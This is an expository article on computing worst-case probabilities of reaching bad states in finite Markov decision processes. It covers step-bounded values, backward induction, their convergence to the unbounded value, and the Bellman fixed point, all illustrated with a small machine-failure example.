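# Worst-Case Reachability in Finite Markov Decision Processes: Step-Bounded Values, Their Limit, and Safety Thresholds

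## What is the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves between states in steps. At each step, any action available in the current state may be chosen. Chance then determines the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the chosen action. The model dates from the 1950s, when the mathematician Richard Bellman applied it to problems such as the inspection and replacement of machines. Engineers and computer scientists now also use MDPs to model network protocols, randomised algorithms, robots and chemical processes.

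Many of these models are used to find out how likely the system is ever to enter a bad state if the open choices go as badly as possible. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, lists this as one of the two essential queries in model checking, the automatic checking of a model against a stated property. The other is the expected use of resources before a task is complete. There is no time limit, so a failure after a million steps counts as much as a failure on the first. Planning and reinforcement learning usually work with a different objective, a sum of rewards in which a discount factor shrinks later rewards. Without the discount, the answer is considerably harder to compute.

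### The model and a small example

A finite MDP consists of

- a finite set of states,
- a finite, non-empty set of actions in each state,
- for each state s and each action a available there, a probability distribution over next states. Write δ(s, a, t) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state t.

Every state has at least one action, so a run of the system never gets stuck. If nothing more can happen in a state, the modeller makes it absorbing by giving it a single action that leads back to the same state with probability 1. To ask about failure, we also need a set B of bad states.

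The running example is a machine with three states: "running", "failed" and "stopped". The only bad state is "failed", and "stopped" means the machine has come to rest safely.

| State | Action | Next: failed | Next: running | Next: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running | rush | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| running | continue | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| failed | stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stopped | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

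"Rush" decides in one step whether the machine fails, with even odds. "Continue" carries a smaller immediate risk, but seven times out of ten the machine is still running afterwards and faces the same choice again. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) teaches the subject with a similar model, in which a system can attempt a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe procedure in that model never leads directly to failure; at worst it returns the system to the start. Here both actions can lead directly to failure, so the table alone does not show which is more likely to cause it in the long run.

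### What the open choices stand for

The table deliberately has no entry for how often "rush" or "continue" happens. According to Forejt and colleagues, an open choice like this can represent the unknown behaviour of an environment that the system interacts with, or the order in which parallel components take their steps. It can also stand for a part of the system that the modeller left out because it is unknown or too complicated, or for the decisions of a controller, a person or program that steers the system.

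Some choices in a model can't be given well-founded probabilities. One example, from *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011), a lecture on the website of the verification tool PRISM, is the unknown attacker on a security protocol. A probability for the attacker's next move would be a claim about how often attackers make that move, and the modeller has no grounds for one. If the guess is wrong, the computed risk will be wrong too, possibly too low. The modeller can instead leave the choice open, compute the risk for every possible way of making it, and report the highest.

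In this sense, the theory treats open choices as if an adversary made them, even if nobody intends harm. In the example, the choice between "rush" and "continue" might depend on an operator whose habits are unknown, a control program that nobody has written yet, or a condition such as temperature that the model omits. The calculation is the same in each case, because a bound that holds for the most damaging choices also holds for careless or random ones.

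The same formulas apply when the target is desirable, but the maximum probability of reaching it is then the best case. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot on a grid that sometimes moves north when it tries to move east, because a navigation component fails. The goal is to choose actions that maximise the probability of reaching an interesting research site. If the target were a cliff edge instead, the maximum would be the worst case.

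### Schedulers

A path is a record of a run: a state, the action taken there, the next state, and so on. Every step must have positive probability in the model. A path can be infinite or finite. A finite path ends at a state and is also called a history, since it records everything that has happened so far.

A scheduler is a rule for making the open choices. Formally, it is a function σ that assigns to each history h a probability distribution over the actions available in the last state of h. Write σ(h)(a) for the probability of action a after history h. The choice may be random and may depend on the entire history. For example, a scheduler may pick "continue" the first time and "rush" the second time, even though the machine is in the same state both times. The choice cannot depend on the future, because the scheduler fixes the action, or the probability of each action, before chance determines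 where that action leads. A scheduler is also called a policy, strategy, adversary or controller.

Textbook definitions differ slightly. *Reachability Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Katoen, 2011) restricts the basic definition to schedulers that do not randomise, and omits actions from the history. Katoen points out that this loses nothing, because the actions can be worked out from the scheduler and the sequence of states. A scheduler that randomises may choose between two actions that lead to the same next state, so the more general definition keeps the actions in the history.

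Once a scheduler is in place, no open choices remain, and what is left is a Markov chain: a process in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. The chain needs a slightly odd set of states. Since the scheduler may react to the whole past, the "current state" of the chain has to be the whole history. From history h, which ends in state s, the chain moves to the longer history "h, then a, then t" with probability

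σ(h)(a) · δ(s, a, t).

The first factor is the probability that the scheduler picks a, and the second is the probability that a leads to t. The induced chain has infinitely many states, even when the MDP has only three, because its states are histories, which can be arbitrarily long. If the scheduler is memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state, then histories ending in the same state can be merged, which gives a chain on the MDP's original states.

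### The probability of a path

To get the probability of a finite path, multiply these factors along it. Take a scheduler that, at the very first step, picks "rush" with probability 0.4 and "continue" with probability 0.6, and always picks "rush" after that. The path on which the machine continues, is still running, rushes and fails has probability

0.6 · 0.7 · 1 · 0.5 = 0.21.

An infinite path can have probability 0 even when every finite stretch of it can occur, because a product of infinitely many factors is often zero. For example, under the scheduler that always continues, the path on which the machine runs forever has probability at most 0.7^n for every n, so its probability is 0. Other infinite paths have positive probability. Under the same scheduler, the machine fails on the first step with probability 0.2 and then stays in "failed" with certainty, so that path has probability 0.2.

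Because adding up the probabilities of single infinite paths does not work in general, the standard construction, which Forejt and colleagues set out, assigns probabilities to sets of paths. The cylinder of a finite path is the set of all infinite paths that begin with it, and its probability is that of the finite path. These probabilities extend in exactly one consistent way to all the sets that can be built from cylinders by taking complements and countable unions. Those sets are the events that have a probability, and the resulting measure depends on the scheduler σ and the starting state s.

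The event "reach B within n steps" contains the infinite paths that are in B at the start or after at most n steps, and "ever reach B" contains those that are in B at some point. P_σ(s, E) denotes the probability of an event E from state s under scheduler σ. Both events are unions of cylinders, one for each finite path from s that ends in B and, for the first event, has at most n steps. There are countably many finite paths, so both events have a well-defined probability under every scheduler.

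For calculations by hand, it helps to keep only the finite paths that enter B for the first time at their last state. No infinite path begins with more than one of these, so their cylinders do not overlap, and the probability of ever reaching B is the sum of their probabilities.

### Two schedulers by hand

Start in "running" and let the scheduler always rush. Only one path enters "failed" for the first time, the one that rushes and fails immediately. Its probability is 0.5, and so

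P(running, ever reach B) = 0.5 for "always rush".

Now let the scheduler continue once and then rush. Two paths lead to a first failure. On one the machine fails while continuing, with probability 0.2. On the other it survives that step still running, rushes and fails, with probability 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35. Together:

P(running, ever reach B) = 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.55 for "continue once, then rush".

So the choice with the lower risk of failure at the first step leads to a higher probability of failure overall. "Continue" brings the machine safely to rest with probability only 0.1, and a machine that is still running can still fail. Within a deadline of one step, however, "always rush" is worse, failing with probability 0.5 compared with 0.2 for the other scheduler. Which scheduler is worst can therefore depend on the number of steps allowed.

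The randomised scheduler above mixes these two schedulers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 at the first step. Its failure probability is the weighted average 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.55 = 0.53, so it lies between theirs.

### The two worst-case values

The worst case is the highest of these probabilities over all schedulers, or more exactly their supremum. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It equals the maximum when there is one, and it still makes sense when the numbers creep towards a limit that none of them attains. The two central quantities are

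V_n(s) = sup over all schedulers σ of P_σ(s, reach B within n steps),

V(s) = sup over all schedulers σ of P_σ(s, ever reach B).

V_n(s) is the step-bounded value and V(s) the unbounded value. In both, σ ranges over all history-dependent schedulers, including randomised ones. Brázdil and colleagues note that for some events no scheduler attains the supremum, so the definition cannot use a maximum instead. For reaching a set of states in a finite MDP, however, an optimal memoryless scheduler exists.

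If s is bad, then V_n(s) = V(s) = 1 for every n ≥ 0. If s is outside B, then V_0(s) = 0, because no step has been taken. A path that reaches B within n steps also does so within n + 1, so V_n(s) never decreases as n grows. It never exceeds V(s) and converges to V(s). In the example, V(failed) = 1 and V(stopped) = 0. From "running", the probability of failing in one step is 0.5 under "rush", 0.2 under "continue", and a value in between for any random mixture, so V_1(running) = 0.5.

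The calculation for "continue once, then rush" shows that V_2(running) and V(running) are at least 0.55, but not that they equal 0.55. Evaluating a single scheduler gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because one of the infinitely many others may reach a bad state with higher probability. An upper bound requires an argument that covers all schedulers, which the recurrence for V_n provides.

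"Worst" applies only to the choice of actions. V(s) is the probability of reaching a bad state when the actions are chosen to make that as likely as possible and random outcomes follow their usual probabilities. If we also assumed the worst possible outcomes, the answer for the machine would always be 1, which is uninformative, because the machine can fail under either action.

### Staying safe

A system avoids failure if it never enters B. Under any one scheduler, the system either reaches B at some point or never does, so the two probabilities add up to 1:

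P_σ(s, ever reach B) = 1 − P_σ(s, never reach B).

Take the supremum over schedulers on both sides. The right-hand side is largest when the chance of staying safe is smallest, which gives

V(s) = 1 − inf over all schedulers σ of P_σ(s, never reach B),

where the infimum is the mirror image of the supremum, the largest number that none of the probabilities falls below. The worst chance of failure is 1 minus the lowest chance of staying safe forever. Katoen uses this to explain why anyone interested in safety computes a maximum: if the probability of reaching B is at most ε under every scheduler, then the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however the open choices turn out.

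The worst case must be calculated from the lowest probability of staying safe. In the example, "always rush" keeps the machine safe with probability 0.5, and "continue once, then rush" does so with probability 0.45. Subtracting 0.5 from 1 gives 0.5, which is too low for the worst case because the second scheduler reaches a bad state with probability 0.55. A designer who controls the choice may well care about the highest probability of staying safe, but finding it is a separate problem that replaces the supremum over schedulers in V with an infimum.

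A path on which the machine runs forever without failing also counts as safe. In the running example, such paths have total probability 0 under any scheduler, since each step ends the run with probability at least 0.3, but in other models a scheduler may be able to keep the machine cycling forever without failing.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The supremum includes schedulers that remember the full history and see the whole state, but real environments often have less information. Suppose a protocol flips a hidden coin and fails if an attacker guesses the result. In an MDP whose state records the coin, some scheduler always guesses correctly, so the worst-case failure probability is 1. An attacker who cannot see the coin succeeds half the time. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, lists partial-observation schedulers as a separate class, whose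 choices depend only on the labels of the states visited so far. Every such scheduler is also history-dependent, so V(s) is still an upper bound on the risk from a poorly informed attacker, but it can be a very loose one.

This is a real drawback, but the modeller accepts it in exchange for a bound that needs no assumptions about who or what makes the choices. Simpler alternatives err in the other direction. One common shortcut resolves every open choice with a fair coin. In the example, each step then leads to "failed" with probability 0.35, back to "running" with 0.35 and to "stopped" with 0.3. If p is the probability of ever failing, then p = 0.35 + 0.35p, so p = 7/13, or about 0.54. This is less than the 0.55 of "continue once, then rush". Brázdil and colleagues point out that tools that simulate a model with uniformly random choices, or with a handful of sampled schedulers, estimate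 a lower bound on the maximum and don't guarantee the upper bound that a safety claim needs.

### Where the problem comes from

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) called a sequence of decisions a policy. Bellman proposed finding only the right decision in the current state, rather than listing all policies and comparing their returns, which the paper considered virtually impossible when outcomes are random. This approach relies on what Bellman named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. One of the paper's examples, a "game of survival", is close to worst-case reachability. Two players each try to ruin the other, and the unknown is the probability that one of them succeeds when both play optimally. If one player's behaviour is fixed, the other faces an MDP with ruin as the target.

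Three years later, in *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) studied a machine with several possible sources of trouble. The state is the number of items produced since each source was last examined. The decisions are to keep producing, inspect or replace, and the aim is to minimize the expected cost per item. The paper's theorem on how the total grows with the number of stages assumes that every state can lead to every other in a single step, whatever the decision. Bellman thought a much weaker assumption would be enough, as long as the system did not split into separate systems. A model with two absorbing states, such as "failed" and "stopped", violates even the weaker assumption, so reachability needed its own results.

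The adversarial reading came from computer science, where people wanted to verify randomised programs that run in parallel. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis credit the model they use to Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985). It is an MDP in a slightly different form. Some states are random and the others are open, and in an open state a scheduler picks the next state, which may depend on the whole history. The running example takes this form if the scheduler moves from "running" to one of two extra random states, "rush chosen" or "continue chosen". Each original step from "running" then takes two steps, but the probability of ever failing stays the same.

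These authors considered a program correct if it met its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. Applied to bad states, this requires V(s) = 0, which is not true of the machine in the example. Many useful systems also fail this requirement, since a small risk is often unavoidable. In 1995 Bianco and de Alfaro published algorithms that check numerical bounds on a probability in systems with both random and open choices, in time polynomial in the size of the system.

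## How is the worst case within a fixed number of steps computed?

V_n(s), the highest probability of reaching B from s within n steps, is a supremum over infinitely many schedulers, so nobody can find it by trying them all. A recurrence gives it exactly after n rounds of arithmetic. With no steps left,

V_0(s) = 1 if s is in B, and V_0(s) = 0 otherwise.

For n ≥ 1, V_n(s) is still 1 if s is in B. For every other state,

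V_n(s) = max over actions a available in s of Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · V_{n−1}(t).

The sum averages the values of the possible next states t with one step fewer to go, weighting each by the probability that action a leads there. The maximum then selects the action with the highest average. The Bellman operator, written Φ, is the rule that turns V_{n−1} into V_n, so V_n = Φ(V_{n−1}). Applying Φ repeatedly, starting from V_0, is called backward induction, though the verification literature usually calls it value iteration.

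### Why the calculation runs backward

The index n counts the steps left before the deadline, not the steps already taken. The calculation starts at the deadline, where no choices remain, and each round moves one step earlier.

The computation has to work backward from the deadline. The risk of choosing "continue" at the first step depends on how dangerous a machine that is still running will be in the remaining steps, and that depends on later choices. Working backward applies Bellman's principle of optimality, and each round needs only the values that the previous round produced. A forward procedure that took the action with the higher immediate risk would always rush, and would return 0.5 for every deadline.

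For the machine, "failed" always has the value 1 and "stopped" always has the value 0, so only "running" takes any work:

V_n(running) = max(0.5, 0.2 + 0.7 · V_{n−1}(running)).

The 0.5 comes from "rush" and the other term from "continue".

| Steps left | Rush | Continue | V_n(running) | Maximising action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | rush |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | continue |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.585 | continue |
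| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6095 | 0.6095 | continue |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62665 | 0.62665 | continue |

"Continue" is more damaging than "rush" whenever V_{n−1}(running) is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With one step left, V_0(running) = 0, so the worst scheduler chooses "rush". With two or more steps left, V_{n−1}(running) is at least 0.5, so it chooses "continue". With five steps left, it therefore continues four times and then rushes.

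Adding up paths by hand confirms the last row. Four attempts to continue cause a failure with probability 0.2 · (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343) = 0.5066. The machine is still running after those attempts with probability 0.7^4 = 0.2401, and rushing then adds half of that, 0.12005, for a total of 0.62665.

### No scheduler does better

V_n(s) is a supremum over schedulers that may randomise and react to the whole history. The recurrence includes neither randomisation nor history, so we need to prove that it computes V_n(s). Until that is proved, x_n(s) denotes the value that the recurrence produces. The two are equal if no scheduler reaches B from s within n steps with probability above x_n(s), and some scheduler reaches it with exactly that probability.

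The upper bound follows by induction on n. If n = 0, the system takes no step, so it has reached B only if it started there. The probability therefore equals x_0(s) under every scheduler.

Now suppose the bound holds for n − 1 steps, for every state and every scheduler. Take any scheduler σ and any state s outside B. (If s is in B, both numbers are 1.) At the first step σ picks action a with probability σ(s)(a), and chance leads to t with probability δ(s, a, t). What σ does after that is a scheduler in its own right. Call it σ_a: it treats a history h that starts in t exactly as σ treats the longer history "s, then a, then h". Therefore

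P_σ(s, reach B within n steps) = Σ_a σ(s)(a) · Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · P_{σ_a}(t, reach B within n − 1 steps).

By the induction hypothesis, the last factor is at most x_{n−1}(t). So the inner sum is at most Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · x_{n−1}(t), which is at most x_n(s) because x_n(s) is the largest such sum over all actions. The outer sum averages these inner sums with weights σ(s)(a), which add up to 1. Since each inner sum is at most x_n(s), their average is too, so the bound holds for n steps.

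Memory gives σ no advantage here. The choices of σ_a may depend on what happened at the first step, but the induction hypothesis holds for every scheduler, including σ_a. Randomising doesn't help either, since it only averages over actions.

### A scheduler that attains the bound

For each k from 1 to n and each state s outside B, let a_k(s) be an action that attains the maximum in the recurrence for x_k(s), with ties broken arbitrarily. Let τ_n be the scheduler that plays a_k(s) in state s with k steps left. After the deadline, or once the system has entered B, τ_n may choose any action.

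This scheduler reaches B from s within n steps with probability exactly x_n(s). The proof is again by induction, and the case n = 0 is the same as before. From a state s outside B, τ_n first plays a_n(s) and then behaves like τ_{n−1}, which by the induction hypothesis reaches B from every state t within n−1 steps with probability x_{n−1}(t). The total probability is therefore Σ_t δ(s, a_n(s), t) · x_{n−1}(t), which equals x_n(s) because a_n(s) is a maximising action.

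So x_n = V_n, and the supremum in the definition of V_n is a maximum. The scheduler τ_n that attains it is step-dependent. It chooses each action deterministically from the current state and the number of steps left, and it is optimal from every starting state. As Forejt and colleagues describe, a program can record the maximising actions as it computes the values. After i steps, the scheduler looks up the entry for n − i steps left. It needs this count in the example because the best action in "running" is "rush" for one number of remaining steps and "continue" for all others.

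The argument relies on each state having finitely many actions. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state model whose initial state has infinitely many actions, numbered from 1. Action i leads to the target with probability 1 − 2^{−i}, so the supremum is 1, but no action attains it.

### Why the steps left are enough

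The idea of the proof, as stated in Jansen's lecture slides *Model checking PCTL on MDPs*, is that the number of steps before the deadline is the only relevant information about the past. This is specific to reaching a set. Once the system has entered B, later steps can't change the outcome, and until then, only its present state and the number of steps left affect whether it will enter B in time.

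For other events with a deadline, the scheduler may also need to remember what has already happened. Suppose a repair crew can restart a failed machine, and the event is "fail at least twice within n steps". The best action for a running machine may then depend on whether it has already failed once. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if each state has finitely many actions, then for any event determined by the first n steps, some scheduler that does not randomise attains the highest probability, but it may depend on the whole history. Their proof unfolds the model into a tree with one node for each history of at most n steps.

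Backward induction also works on such a tree, but the tree is usually far too large. If every state has two actions and each action has two outcomes, there are 4^n histories of length n from a given start, which is more than a trillion for n = 20. The recurrence for reaching B treats all histories that end in the same state with the same number of steps left as one case, so for n = 20 it needs only 20 values per state. For the event "fail at least twice", the modeller can reduce the computation in a similar way by adding a counter of failures (0, 1, or 2 or more) to the state, which turns the event back into reaching a set.

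### The algorithm and its cost

```
input: a finite MDP, the bad states B, a number of steps n

for each state s:
    old[s] := 1 if s is in B, otherwise 0

for k = 1, 2, ..., n:
    for each state s:
        if s is in B:
            new[s] := 1
        else:
            new[s] := max over actions a of Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · old[t]
            action[k][s] := an action that attains this maximum   (optional)
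    old := new

return old
```

When the algorithm ends, old[s] is V_n(s) for every state s. Each pass over k does one multiplication and one addition for every transition with positive probability, then compares the results for the different actions. A model with m such transitions therefore takes about n · m multiplications.

If only the values matter, two lists of numbers are enough, one for the old values and one for the new. Returning the scheduler as well requires n tables, each with one action per state. For example, a benchmark model of the network protocol Zeroconf in the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues has 1,870,338 states. Two lists of 8-byte numbers for it take up about 30 megabytes, while a scheduler for 1,000 steps would have almost 1.9 billion entries. If the maximising action rarely changes, as is often the case, it is enough to store the changes. The machine's scheduler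 changes only once, from "rush" with one step left to "continue" with two or more.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, point out that properties with a step bound need only a finite number of rounds. The computation therefore has a definite end, and its result is exact apart from rounding. Rounding is hard to avoid because the exact values get longer with each step. V_n(running) has n decimal places, so after a thousand steps an exact calculation would have to carry a thousand digits. Very long deadlines are a problem even with rounding, because the computation takes n rounds, and n grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write it. When n is written in binary, the problem is complete for exponential time.

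### One list or two

Keeping a single list and overwriting each value as soon as the new one is ready saves memory, but it gives wrong answers for a fixed deadline, because a value already updated in the current pass allows one step too many. Forejt and colleagues describe this method as the Gauss–Seidel variant of value iteration. It works well for the unbounded value, where it was faster than the standard method in all eight of their test problems. On one model of a consensus protocol, it needed 35,403 passes instead of 70,681.

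A worked example in Jansen's slides, reproduced from an older paper on probabilistic temporal logic, contains this very slip. Two states, s and t, feed into each other. In s one action leads to t with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dead end, while another leads to the target with probability 1/4 and otherwise to a dead end. From t the system moves to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to s. The recurrence is

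V_n(s) = max(V_{n−1}(t)/2, 1/4) and V_n(t) = 1/2 + V_{n−1}(s)/2.

This gives 1/4, 1/4 and 5/16 for s in the first three rounds, and 1/2, 5/8 and 5/8 for t. The example lists 21/32 for t in the third round because it uses the new value of s, 5/16, where the recurrence calls for the old one, 1/4. This is the correct value for four steps. The error is harmless in the example, which only asks which values are above 1/4, but it could have caused a false alarm with a tighter threshold.

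### All shorter deadlines at once

The algorithm computes V_1, V_2 and so on before V_n, so one run also gives the worst-case value for every shorter deadline. Hahn and Hartmanns (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, recommend reporting the whole sequence as a cumulative distribution function, which requires no extra computation.

That name can mislead when choices are open. In the example, a scheduler must rush immediately to attain V_1(running) but continue first to attain V_2(running), so no single scheduler attains both. The sequence gives an upper limit on the failure probability at each deadline separately, and it need not describe how failures build up over time in any one system.

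The same paper covers limits on quantities other than steps, such as the number of times a device retransmits a message. The traditional method adds the amount used so far to the state, which can make the model up to n times as large for a budget of n. One of Hahn and Hartmanns's algorithms avoids this by running the induction over the budget. For each additional unit, it recomputes the values of all states, using the previous round's values for whatever happens after a unit has been used. A round can include any number of steps that use none of the budget, so each round is itself an unbounded problem, and the algorithm no longer guarantees an exact answer after finitely many rounds.

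Other variants need only small changes to the recurrence. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest probability over all schedulers, and the same proof works with the inequality reversed. This minimum is the relevant value when the target is desirable. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a requirement that a robot reach its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8 under every scheduler. To count only runs that avoid certain forbidden states on the way to the target, it is enough to set the value of those states to 0.

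### "Within n steps" and "after exactly n steps"

A system can enter a bad state and leave it again. It has then reached B within n steps, but it may not be in B when the n steps are over. Let E_n(s) be the highest probability, over all schedulers, of being in B after exactly n steps. Its recurrence starts from the same values, E_0 = V_0, and uses the same maximum,

E_n(s) = max over actions a of Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · E_{n−1}(t),

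but it applies this formula to every state, including those in B. For V_n the value of a bad state stays at 1, since nothing that happens later can undo the failure.

In the running example, V_n(running) and E_n(running) are equal for n ≥ 1 because a failed machine stays failed. They can differ if we change one row of the model so that a crew clears away a failed machine, and "failed" leads to "stopped" with probability 1. This leaves the values of V_n(running) unchanged but not those of E_n(running). With two steps left, rushing first puts the machine in "stopped" after the second step, whether or not it fails at the first. The best chance of finding it in "failed" after the second step is to continue and then rush, which succeeds with probability 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35.

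| n | Within n steps: V_n(running) | After exactly n steps: E_n(running) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.245 |

E_n(s) is never larger than V_n(s), since a system that is in B after n steps has also reached B within n steps. In this model E_n(s) falls as n grows, while V_n(s) never does. Computing E_n instead of V_n therefore understates the risk, and in this model the error grows with n.

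The standard remedy is to make every bad state absorbing, which Hahn and Hartmanns do while building the model. This doesn't change the probability of reaching B within n steps, because that probability depends only on what happens up to the first entry into B. A system that enters B can no longer leave, so it is in B after exactly n steps if and only if it has reached B within n steps. In the modified model, E_n therefore equals V_n, and the recurrence no longer needs a special case for bad states.

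Some questions concern an exact time, such as the expected length of a queue after 200 steps, which Forejt and colleagues mention. They compute such quantities with the recurrence for E_n, starting from the queue length in each state instead of from 0 and 1. One can express a question about an exact time as one about reaching a set by adding a step counter to the state and counting only the bad states at time n as targets. This requires a copy of the model for each step.

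The exact version can be much harder. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) compares the two versions for the question of whether some scheduler succeeds with probability 1. For "within n steps", an algorithm can answer this in time polynomial in the size of the input, even if n is written in binary. For "after exactly n steps", the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The first problem is easier because the set of states with V_n(s) = 1 can only grow with n, so it stops changing after at most as many rounds as there are states. The set with E_n(s) = 1 may never stop changing. For example, if a system alternates between a bad state and a good one, a run that starts in the bad state is there after exactly n steps only when n is even.

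## Why do the step-bounded values converge to the unbounded worst case?

Backward induction computes V_n(s), the worst case for a deadline of n steps. Most safety requirements have no deadline, and no fixed number of rounds covers every run of the system. A limit theorem closes the gap:

V(s) = lim V_n(s) as n → ∞, for every state s.

V_n(s) is therefore as close to the unbounded worst case as we like if the deadline is late enough. This needs a proof because the worst scheduler can change with the deadline. In the running example, the worst scheduler for n steps continues n − 1 times and then rushes, so every deadline has a different one. Even so, some single scheduler always comes as close as we like to the limit of these maximum failure probabilities when there is no deadline. This can fail for minimum probabilities, but only in infinite models.

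### The proof

V_n(s) never decreases as n grows, and it never exceeds 1 because it is a probability. A non-decreasing sequence with an upper bound converges to its supremum, so V_n(s) has a limit.

Next, fix one scheduler σ and compare its chances with and without a deadline. Let D_k be the event that the system enters B for the first time at step k. These events don't overlap. "Reach B within n steps" is the union of D_0 up to D_n, and "ever reach B" is the union of all of them, since a path that reaches B at all does so after finitely many steps. So

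P_σ(s, reach B within n steps) = P_σ(s, D_0) + … + P_σ(s, D_n),

and P_σ(s, ever reach B) is the infinite sum of the same terms. Because the terms are non-negative, the infinite sum is the supremum of the finite ones:

P_σ(s, ever reach B) = sup over n of P_σ(s, reach B within n steps).

Under the scheduler that always continues, D_k has probability 0.2 · 0.7^(k−1) for k ≥ 1. The machine fails within n steps with probability (2/3)(1 − 0.7^n) and eventually fails with probability 2/3.

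It remains to bring in all the schedulers. Substituting the last formula into the definition of V gives

V(s) = sup over σ of sup over n of P_σ(s, reach B within n steps)
= sup over n of sup over σ of P_σ(s, reach B within n steps)
= sup over n of V_n(s) = lim V_n(s).

The second line swaps the two suprema, which doesn't change the value. The probabilities of reaching B can be arranged in a table with a row for each scheduler and a column for each deadline. Whether we first take the supremum of each row or of each column, the supremum of the results is the smallest number that no entry exceeds.

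The theorem also means that, for any ε > 0, some scheduler reaches B with probability above V(s) − ε within some finite number of steps. The same bound holds for a worst-case scheduler, even if it can take arbitrarily long to reach B.

### What the proof does not need

The proof uses no property of the set of schedulers, so it also works for schedulers that don't randomise, or for memoryless ones, provided that V_n and V are defined over the same class. Restricting the class can change the individual values. For example, if the machine's scheduler must be memoryless and can't randomise, its only options are "always rush" and "always continue", and the highest probability of failing within two steps drops from 0.55 to 0.5. Backward induction computes V_n for the full class, so the theorem for a smaller class doesn't provide an algorithm for computing its values.

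Convergence doesn't require a finite model either, or a scheduler that attains the supremum. *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) gives an example, due to Strauch, that is easy to restate for reachability. The states are 1, 2, 3, …, plus a bad state and a safe end state. In state i the scheduler can either stop, which leads to the bad state with probability 1 − 1/i and otherwise to the safe end state, or move on to state i + 1. With n steps left in state 1, the worst scheduler moves on n − 1 times and then stops, so V_n(1) = 1 − 1/n. These values converge to V(1) = 1, but no scheduler attains it. A scheduler that stops in state i reaches the bad state with probability below 1, and one that moves on forever never reaches it.

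The proof needs an event that happens at some finite step if it happens at all. "Visit B infinitely often" is not such an event, because after any finite number of steps it is still undecided whether the visits will continue.

### The limit in the running example

From two steps onward, "continue" is the maximising action in "running", so for n ≥ 2

V_n(running) = 0.2 + 0.7 · V_{n−1}(running).

The number that this formula leaves unchanged solves v = 0.2 + 0.7v, which gives v = 2/3. Subtracting the recurrence from this equation shows how the distance to 2/3 shrinks:

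2/3 − V_n(running) = 0.7 · (2/3 − V_{n−1}(running)).

The distance starts at 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 for n = 1, and each further step multiplies it by 0.7. Hence, for n ≥ 1,

V_n(running) = 2/3 − (1/6) · 0.7^(n−1), and V(running) = 2/3.

| Steps n | V_n(running) | "Always continue" within n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.62665 | 0.55462 |
| 10 | 0.65994 | 0.64783 |
| 20 | 0.66648 | 0.66613 |

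The power 0.7^(n−1) is always positive, so V_n(running) stays below 2/3 for every n. "Always continue" attains 2/3 when there is no deadline, but for every finite deadline another scheduler does better by rushing at the last step. Because V_n approaches V from below, a step-bounded value can make a system look safer than it is. The machine fails within 10 steps with probability at most 0.65994, but its worst-case probability of ever failing is 2/3, which is above 0.66. How quickly the values converge in general and when it is safe to stop are separate, harder questions.

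### V solves the Bellman equation

The limit theorem describes V as the limit of the step-bounded values V_n, but V can also be described without them. This second description uses the Bellman operator Φ, which turns V_{n−1} into V_n and can be applied to any vector x that assigns a number x(s) to each state s. If s is in B, Φ(x)(s) is 1. Otherwise, it is the maximum, over the actions available in s, of the expected value of x at the next state.

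A fixed point of Φ is a vector x that solves the Bellman equation x = Φ(x). For vectors, x ≤ y means that x(s) ≤ y(s) for every state s. The operator Φ is monotone, meaning that if x ≤ y, then Φ(x) ≤ Φ(y). This holds because raising the successors' values cannot lower the averages or their maximum.

To prove that V is a fixed point, take a state s outside B. For every action a and every n ≥ 1, the recurrence gives

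Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · V_{n−1}(t) ≤ V_n(s) ≤ V(s).

As n grows, the left-hand side tends to Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · V(t). This sum is therefore at most V(s) for every action, so Φ(V) ≤ V. Conversely, since V_{n−1} ≤ V and Φ is monotone, V_n = Φ(V_{n−1}) ≤ Φ(V) for every n. Letting n grow gives V ≤ Φ(V).

### The induction rule

Φ may have other fixed points, but none of them is smaller than V in any state. This follows from a more general rule:

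if x has all its entries in [0, 1] and Φ(x) ≤ x, then V ≤ x.

The proof compares x with the values from backward induction. In a bad state, Φ(x) is 1, so x must be 1 there too. Everywhere else x is at least 0. Hence V_0 ≤ x. If V_{n−1} ≤ x for some n, then

V_n = Φ(V_{n−1}) ≤ Φ(x) ≤ x.

So V_n ≤ x for every n, and V ≤ x by the limit theorem. In particular, this holds for every x in [0, 1] with Φ(x) = x. Since V is itself a fixed point, it is the least fixed point of Φ in [0, 1].

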